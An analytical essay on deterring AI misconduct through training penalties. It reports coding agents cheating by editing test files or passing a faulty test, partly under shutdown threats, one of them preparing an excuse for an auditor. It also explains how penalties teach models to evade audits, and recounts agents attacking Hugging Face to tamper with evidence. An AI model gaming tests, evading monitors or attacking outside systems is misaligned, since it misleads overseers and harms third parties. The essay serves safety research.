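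Two other problems do make the average deduction too low. First, if the audits never recognise some form of misconduct, *p* is zero for that form, and so is the average deduction, however large the multiplier. Second, developers often "clip" extreme scores, or the adjustments that follow from them, so that a single attempt can't change the model too much. Suppose the largest deduction allowed is 10*h*.

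| *p* | Deduction needed | Deduction after clipping | Average deduction per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4*h* | 4*h* | *h* |
| 10% | 10*h* | 10*h* | *h* |
| 5% | 20*h* | 10*h* | 0.5*h* |
| 1% | 100*h* | 10*h* | 0.1*h* |

Clipping works like a penalty ceiling, and the lowest workable *p* is again the harm divided by the ceiling, or 10% here. The developer could divide every score by ten so that a deduction of 100*h* fits under the limit. But this would also shrink the ordinary scores that the model learns its job from, and the rare deductions could outweigh them.

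### Training away only what auditors catch

A single multiplier for all misconduct can also make some kinds of it more common. Suppose a model sometimes misbehaves in two equally harmful ways, and audits catch one 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If both are equally common, the average detection rate is 27.5%, so the developer sets every deduction at *h*/0.275, or 3.64*h*. Suppose also that either kind of misconduct raises the model's score by 0.6*h*, whether or not audits catch it, and that the deduction applies only when they do.

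| | Caught 50% of the time | Caught 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average deduction | 1.82*h* | 0.18*h* |
| Average effect on the score | −1.22*h* | +0.42*h* |
| Deduction that would average *h* | 2*h* | 20*h* |

The two deductions are right on average, but training makes the easily caught form rarer and the harder-to-catch form more common. This happens even if the model doesn't plan to hide anything, because it keeps doing what scores well.

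This would look like progress in the developer's own records. Suppose the model initially commits 100 acts of each kind, and the audits catch 55 of the 200. If training replaces all the easily caught acts with the other kind, the model still commits 200 acts, but the audits catch only ten, so recorded misconduct falls by 82%.

A separate multiplier for each form would fix this if the developer knew how often it caught each one. A developer that wants to eliminate both forms could also deduct 20*h* for either. The expected penalty for the easily caught form would then far exceed *h*, but this does no harm as long as audits rarely flag honest work. Neither solution works for a third form of misconduct that audits never detect.

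Criminologists call it "restrictive deterrence" when sanctions change how people offend but not whether they do. For example, a drug dealer may respond to the threat of arrest by getting better at spotting undercover police. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in AI training, where penalising a model's visible reasoning has made that reasoning less informative to monitors. They don't claim that the mechanism is the same in people and machines.

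A possible difficulty for Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal is that, if the only way to sanction an AI system is to penalise it in training, the sanction may teach it to evade detection. To reduce this risk, developers can monitor the system using evidence that they don't use to set penalties. In the example above, a more thorough check whose results never affected the score could reveal that all 200 acts were still happening. If the developer then deducted points based on that check, the model could learn to evade it too.

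### Telling coding agents about an auditor

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether a warning about an auditor stops coding agents from cheating. Five models were given 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

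In half of the 600 attempts, Ozer and Nti told the agents that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. They also varied the pressure on the agents by mentioning repeated failures or a threat of shutdown in some versions. They counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test.

Two Claude models never cheated, so the warning could not reduce their cheating. The other three models cheated in 65% to 86% of their attempts. Overall, the warning multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.02. Ozer and Nti had preregistered this comparison as one of four hypotheses. After correction for testing all four, the p-value was 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they don't count the effect as established.

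The overall figure also hides large differences between models. Ozer and Nti added the last two models in the table after the registered experiment.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The models' statements about deterrence did not predict their behavior. In an earlier part of the study, the models explained why they would refuse to take a shortcut in imaginary dilemmas. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes gave the risk of being caught as their main reason, yet the warning had little or no effect on them. GPT-5.6 never gave that as its main reason, but it cheated less when given the warning.

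The warning did affect what DeepSeek and Qwen reasoned about. Among attempts where they cheated, the share in which they considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one case, Qwen edited the test file and reasoned that a human auditor would understand. An agent that expects an audit may therefore prepare an excuse instead of changing its behaviour.

A clearer instruction worked far better than the warning. Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority over the tests, and that they should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. None cheated in 280 attempts, although five of the seven had previously cheated in 88% of comparable attempts. Much of the cheating apparently came from unclear priorities, and a penalty would be a clumsy way to fix those.

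However, models do not always follow clear rules. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, most models followed a plainly stated rule when nothing else interfered. Compliance fell when an employee said that a purchase was urgent, and even an explicit instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked fully restored it in only one of the twelve models.

Ozer and Nti's warning mentioned no penalty, so the study didn't vary severity. Its results are some evidence of how agents respond to a higher chance of being noticed, but not of whether they would respond to a penalty of *h*/*p*.

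### When detection comes too late

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI test shared a message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the attack as a mean-field game, a mathematical description of a large population in which each member responds to the group's overall behavior instead of to particular individuals.

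In Graber's model, agents have obtained answers by illegitimate means and attack in order to tamper with the evidence. An agent that gets caught is stopped and scores zero. Leaving aside any benefit to other agents, an attack is worthwhile only if the agent's confidence that someone will check its methods is above

η/(ψ + η),

where η is the rate at which it expects attackers to get caught and ψ is the rate at which an attacker manages to alter the evidence. If ψ is 1, raising η from 0.5 to 4 raises this threshold from 33% to 80%. The threat of detection can therefore prevent an attack in this model, provided that agents believe in it.

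In the real attack, the threat never materialised while the agents were active, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, a week after activity on the message board had wound down. Graber remarks that agents that watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence would weaken unless detection was sometimes real and visible. This is plausible, but it isn't a result of the model, in which agents don't learn about the risk.

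Deterrence could erode quickly when agents see others go unpunished. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of being caught is equally likely to be 25% or 1%, for an average of 13%. It then sees ten other agents break the rule and go unpunished, which would happen about 6% of the time if the chance was 25% and 90% of the time if it was 1%. The agent should now lower its estimate of the chance of being caught to about 2.4%. For a penalty of 7.7*h*, this reduces the expected penalty from *h* to less than 0.2*h*.

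Large multipliers make this more likely, because they are used when punishment is rare. When *p* is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 violations in a row will go unpunished, even if the enforcer keeps its promise.

Okamoto and colleagues found some evidence that models react to what happens to other agents. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company's agent had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Telling models that another agent had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, lowering compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models.

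Graber suggests planting decoy credentials that no legitimate task would use and that alert the defender when an agent tries them. Decoys would raise the real chance of detection and could catch an agent while it was still active. But his model treats the risk of detection as known, so it doesn't show how agents would behave if they only suspected that some credentials were decoys.
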